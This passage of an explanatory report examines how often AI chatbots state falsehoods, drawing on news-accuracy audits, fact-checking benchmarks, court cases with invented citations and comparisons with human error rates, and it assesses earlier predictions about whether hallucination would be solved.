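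The EBU cautions that the results from many broadcasters cannot be compared directly with the first BBC study. The BBC's own part of the new study is more comparable, and its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Both studies predate GPT-5, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of current chatbots.

### Answers that change from day to day

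The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a chatbot benchmark in 2026. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

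The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and others gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country. A chatbot could also be wrong one day and right the next. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

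Answers can vary because a model usually draws each token partly at random, and because search results and the models themselves change, so a single test can mislead. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in seven, a one-day audit has a six-in-seven chance of missing the error, even though a seventh of the people who ask will get a false answer. Repeating the test daily exposes such errors, but 22 questions still don't represent everything people ask.

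Full Fact found more errors in an earlier trial that used harder material. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, on subjects including fake images and rumors about wars. Some models gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims, so a published correction evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when a chatbot could in principle find it.

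### Invented citations in court

Some errors become public because a judge catches them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

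| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 |
| July 16, 2025 | 212 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The counts come, in order, from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Jones (2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the software vendor Vaquill. Of the latest total, 1,492 cases are from the United States. The database grew by about two cases a day in early summer 2025 and about four a day over the following year, and has grown by about five a day since June 2026.

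These are case reports, like a doctor's accounts of individual patients. They prove that the error happens and can do harm, but they don't show how often. The number of cases depends on several things at once:

Cases = filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation that nobody removes × share of those that a court detects and writes about

If three times as many people used AI for their filings, models invented citations half as often, and courts caught twice as large a share, the count would triple. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented citations. Some courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule may prevent some invented citations and make courts more likely to notice the rest.

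The count also lags behind the technology. A decision may come months after the filing, and the person who wrote the filing may have used a free or outdated model. The total could therefore rise even as the newest models' error rate falls.

Tests of legal research tools can give an error rate because the total number of answers is known. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools, even though these tools look up legal documents before answering. Those rates include answers that misdescribe real cases, and they apply to research questions rather than to finished filings, which a careful lawyer would check.

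### How often people get facts wrong

Newspapers make a natural comparison because reporters also write fluent accounts that readers tend to trust. In *Accuracy Matters*, Scott Maier (2005) surveyed about 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited. These sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, including errors of judgment, such as what a story emphasized. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) report factual errors alone in 48% of stories in American newspapers, 52% in Italian ones and 60% in Swiss ones.

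This 48% is not directly comparable with the 20% in the EBU study, so the two figures don't show that chatbots are more accurate than reporters. The newspaper figure includes small mistakes such as misspelled names, while the EBU figure counts only major problems. The people who checked the newspaper stories knew details of the events that no outside reviewer could have verified. Reporters also have to establish facts that nobody has yet published, while the assistants mostly restated published news, including any mistakes in it.

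Converting to errors per claim removes the effect of length. If a newspaper story contained 30 independent claims, a 48% chance of at least one error would correspond to an error rate of about 2.2% per claim. GPT-5.2's rate on ChatGPT prompts was 0.8% per claim. But the figure of 30 claims is an assumption, and the two rates come from different tasks and different checkers.

Scholarly citations allow a closer comparison. Researchers have repeatedly taken statements from medical papers, read the sources cited for them, and judged whether the sources support the statements. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled these studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. About 17% of the statements misrepresented their source, and about half of those errors were serious. (Mistakes in the reference itself, such as a wrong page number, are a separate measure.)

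HalluHard applies nearly the same test to chatbots. The best system it tested failed about 30% of the time, which is more often than published medical authors but less than ten times as often. The comparison still favors the authors in some ways. They chose their topics, usually within their own specialty, and had months to write and peer reviewers to check their work, while the model had to answer difficult questions immediately.

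A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, the same access to sources and similar time, and would let both decline to answer. Reviewers would apply one definition of error without knowing who wrote each answer. The right human standard depends on what the model replaces. It is a friend's memory if the user would otherwise have asked a friend, and a colleague who looks up every case if the user is a lawyer preparing a filing.

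People and language models could have the same error rate and still make different kinds of errors. A doctor who misreports a study has usually cited a real one, so a reader who looks it up can find the mistake and often the correct result. If a model invents a case, looking it up shows only that the case doesn't exist.

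## Earlier predictions about hallucination and how they fared

Shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some people began predicting that hallucinations would soon end, and others that they never would. The optimists often gave deadlines, and models were still hallucinating after each one that has passed. The skeptics mostly gave no deadline or made a very safe prediction, so the fact that models still hallucinate is only weak evidence for their theories.

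### Optimists with deadlines

The first forecast in the table, Hoffman's, is second-hand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, recalled it in The Jakarta Post's *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025). He says he offered to bet $100,000 against it and Hoffman declined. Suleyman posted his forecast on Twitter. Altman was answering a professor in Delhi, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that … 'hallucinations' will ever go away*. Habib's forecast comes from Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, and Li's claim comes from a conference report quoted by Slashdot.

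| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reid Hoffman, founder of LinkedIn | Hallucinations will go away | Three months |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI | "Largely eliminated by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 |
| June 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | A "much, much better place", and people will have stopped talking about the problem | December 2024 to June 2025 |
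| April 2024 | Raza Habib, head of Humanloop | Solvable "within a year" | April 2025 |
| October 2024 | Robin Li, head of Baidu | "Pretty much been solved" | Already met |

Altman's second prediction clearly failed. In June 2025, two years after he spoke, Axios published *Why AI is still making things up*, which blamed developers for putting speed and scale first. His first prediction is harder to judge. Web search had raised GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA from 38% to 90%. But in OpenAI's tests on realistic prompts, published that August, about a fifth of the answers from GPT-4o and o3 contained major errors, even with browsing.

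Suleyman's forecast was wrong if he meant the start of 2025. If he meant the end of the year, whether he was right depends on the measure. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims on ordinary prompts contained an error, which one could call "largely eliminated". It also found a major error in 5.8% of the responses.

Habib was optimistic because, he said, a model's confidence corresponds well to whether it is right before post-training, and training on people's preferences undoes this. On this view, developers only had to preserve that correspondence. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 supports his explanation, at least for multiple-choice questions, but a model must still learn to abstain when its confidence is low. The year in Habib's prediction ended in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3, which gave twice as many wrong answers on PersonQA as o1.

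Li said that people could already "basically trust" the answers of a chatbot based on a leading model. That month, OpenAI released SimpleQA, on which its best model at the time, o1-preview, gave more wrong answers than right ones. SimpleQA's questions were deliberately hard, but a few months later the BBC's audit of news answers used more ordinary questions and found significant problems in half of the answers.

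### Nielsen's straight line

Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, based his forecast in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (2025) on a public leaderboard of 102 models. He found release dates for 72 of them and fitted a straight line to their hallucination rates. The line fell by 3 percentage points a year and would reach zero in February 2027.

He then plotted 62 models by size. The rate fell by 3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the trend line reached zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size he expected around 2027. He noted that the two estimates matched. But the match is not independent confirmation, because both lines come from the same leaderboard and models grew over the period, so much of the same improvement appears in both charts.

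The predicted date for zero also depends on treating all models as one group. A line that falls 3 points a year and reaches zero in February 2027 would be at about 6% in February 2025, when Nielsen published it. The best model on the leaderboard, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, was already at 0.8%. At the same pace, the best models would have reached zero by May 2025 and then an impossible negative error rate.

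How fast the error rate falls also depends on the test. Nielsen cites a study in which ChatGPT invented 40% of its references with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4, which was released about half a year later.

Vectara's leaderboard covers only summaries of supplied documents, so a zero on it would not have meant that models had stopped stating falsehoods from memory. Nielsen's line for the leaderboard had fallen to just below 4% by November 2025. Vectara then switched to longer articles, on which the best models had rates of about 3% and several leading ones exceeded 10%. Because the articles changed, the new results can't strictly test his line, but they don't suggest that rates are approaching zero. Claude Fable 5.2 still gets about 12% of the closed-book questions in AA-Omniscience wrong, two months before the line reaches zero.

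Nielsen himself did not expect the rate to reach zero in 2027, because the last few kinds of error usually take more work to eliminate than people expect. He thought hallucinations would probably be insignificant in most domains by then. That forecast has held up better, at least for everyday questions to a chatbot that can search the web. It looks worse for law, where courts have been reporting about five new cases of invented material a day.

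### "This isn't fixable"

In O'Brien's article, the linguist Emily Bender said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable." She argued that a language model only selects plausible next words, so its text is correct "by chance". Her prediction has no deadline and has not been refuted, since all later models still make errors.

Bender's explanation has fared less well. If "by chance" means that a model's answers have no reliable connection to the truth, the evidence is against it. Gemma 3 27B made far fewer errors when its confidence was high, and the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. Bender may have meant that nothing in the procedure is designed to produce true answers. That is a fair description of pretraining, but developers can reward correct answers in post-training, and a search tool gives the model text to check its answer against.

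Bender also predicted that if models became right more often, their remaining errors would probably be harder to notice because they would be more obscure. The experiments on model size support this prediction, her most specific. From the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest, the rate of wrong or missing details fell much less than the rate of wrong subjects. A reader is more likely to notice a biography of the wrong person than a wrong birthplace.

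In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with "high confidence" that hallucinations would continue to "haunt" generative AI that year, and they did. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that GPT-5 had not solved them and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

Marcus's prediction could hardly have failed, because any noticeable number of errors would have confirmed it. It also included no estimate of how much error rates would change. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, GPT-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3, but the prediction would have been just as correct without any improvement.

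His claims about scaling are more informative. He argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce human-level general intelligence and that developers were making only "mild improvements" without solving hallucination. One of his examples was Grok 3, which its developer had trained with 15 times as much computation as Grok 2. It gave him a confident report of an earthquake in Billings, Montana, on a day when none had occurred.

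Such an example shows that errors persist but not whether they have become rarer. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had broader knowledge than GPT-4o and gave wrong answers to 37% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. That is a large reduction for a model that does not reason before it answers. Marcus was right that more scale had not eliminated the problem, but "mild" understates how much it reduced errors.

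### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a mathematical argument. Current language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token on the basis of the tokens before it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. In a slide from a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

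P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of error per token, is one in a thousand, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance of being correct, a 1,000-token answer 37%, and a 10,000-token answer about one in 22,000. LeCun concluded that auto-regressive models "cannot be made factual" without a major redesign. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that training can reduce e but not eliminate the problem. In September 2025 he again called the models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

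*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but points out that the formula requires errors to be independent and unrecoverable. Real errors cluster, so fewer answers contain an error than the formula implies.

Recovery makes a larger difference. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability r, at each token, of getting back on track. The chance that it is on track at token n is then:

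P(on track) = [r + e(1 − e − r)^n] / (e + r)

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With any higher r, the chance levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table shows an invented example with e = 0.001.

| Chance of recovery per token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Models can recover after making an unsupported claim. In Chakrabarti's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time.

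A reasoning model can make a mistake in its working text, notice it and still give the reader a correct final answer. GPT-5 gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA with reasoning on, though GPT-5 mini gave more when it reasoned for longer. In a finished biography, the reader still sees a false sentence even if a correct one follows it. If "correct" means that the whole text contains no error, LeCun's formula is a reasonable first approximation.

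Miranda considers systems in which a separate program, a verifier, checks the model's work. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure falls exponentially as the model makes more independent attempts. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being correct, the chance that ten all fail is 0.63^10, or about 1%. Programs that check mathematical proofs are nearly perfect verifiers. But an obscure person's birthday can be checked only against a source that records it, so verification helps least with the facts that models most often get wrong.

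The formula also does little to explain many of the errors researchers have measured. SimpleQA answers are too short for errors to compound much, yet Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of them wrong. Compounding is not specific to autoregressive models either. Any author, human or machine, who makes n independent claims, each with probability e of being wrong, will get them all right with probability (1 − e)^n.

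The discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* includes a different version of the argument, that a long output drifts into text unlike any the model was trained on, so its predictions become unreliable. One participant replies that text can be statistically unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. Whether the predictions become unreliable therefore depends on how well the model generalizes, which has to be tested and cannot be derived from the formula.

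### Group forecasts and surveys

In June 2023, the month of Altman's forecast, the prediction site Metaculus opened the question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (Metaculus, 2023). The comparison was with GPT-4 at its release, and the deadline was June 30, 2025. Sixty-five people made forecasts, and the question resolved as "No". The community's listed forecast is a 10% chance of "Yes".

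That makes the group look more skeptical than it was. Metaculus also lists a "baseline score" of −85.7 for the community. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored zero, and −85.7 corresponds to a constant forecast of about 72% for "Yes". The forecasters must have leaned toward "Yes" for much of the two years.

The meaning of the 10% also depends on how one measures "5x less". With web search, GPT-4o answered at least 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while without it the model got 61% wrong. By that comparison, search alone had cut wrong answers at least sixfold three months before the deadline. However, GPT-4o is not the original GPT-4, and GPT-4.5, which answered from memory, made more than half as many errors as GPT-4o. A forecaster therefore had to predict both how much models would improve and which comparison the judges would accept. A question about whether hallucinations will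 be "fixed" has the same ambiguity and doesn't specify a number.

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes the best-known survey of researchers. Around 60% disagreed that "either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved", as the report summarizes the question. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

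The other 40% did not necessarily expect a solution, because some may have been neutral. The report doesn't give the exact question or the number who answered it. That number may be well below 475, since only a little over half of the respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning. The summary also combines factuality with trustworthiness, which also covers robustness and respect for human values, and which 59% of respondents considered ill-defined. A person could therefore have expected false statements to become rare and still have disagreed.

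To show that factuality was "far from solved", the report noted that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models answered less than half of SimpleQA correctly in December 2024. (It credits the test to Google, but OpenAI made it.) A little over a year later, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly. The majority was right that no solution was close, but the report's example quickly went out of date. In July 2026, AAAI held a panel discussion on the subject instead of a new survey. Smith (2026) still called preventing false outputs "AI's toughest problem" when introducing the discussion in *AAAI presidential panel*.

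### Mistakes common to both sides

Forecasters on both sides used words such as "solved" and "fixable" without choosing a measure, so each side could claim that the same result supported its prediction. After GPT-5's release, Altman could correctly have pointed to the large drop in major errors since o3, and Marcus to the new model's remaining hallucinations.

Nielsen and LeCun made more precise predictions, but Nielsen assumed a constant yearly decline and LeCun a constant chance of an unrecoverable error. Neither allowed for changes in how people build and use the models. Web search and training to abstain have since removed many errors, sometimes within a single model generation. Such gains can also reverse, as they partly did when GPT-5.2 guessed more often than GPT-5.1, so one year's change in either direction is a poor guide to later years.

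Many forecasters also confused the direction of the error rate with its eventual level. Optimists predicted that errors would disappear because they were falling, and skeptics played down the fall because some errors remained. One of the more accurate forecasts in O'Brien's 2023 article came from Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, which sells software for writing marketing copy. He didn't know whether the models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep getting better. He has been right so far, though a decline of any size would have fit his forecast.
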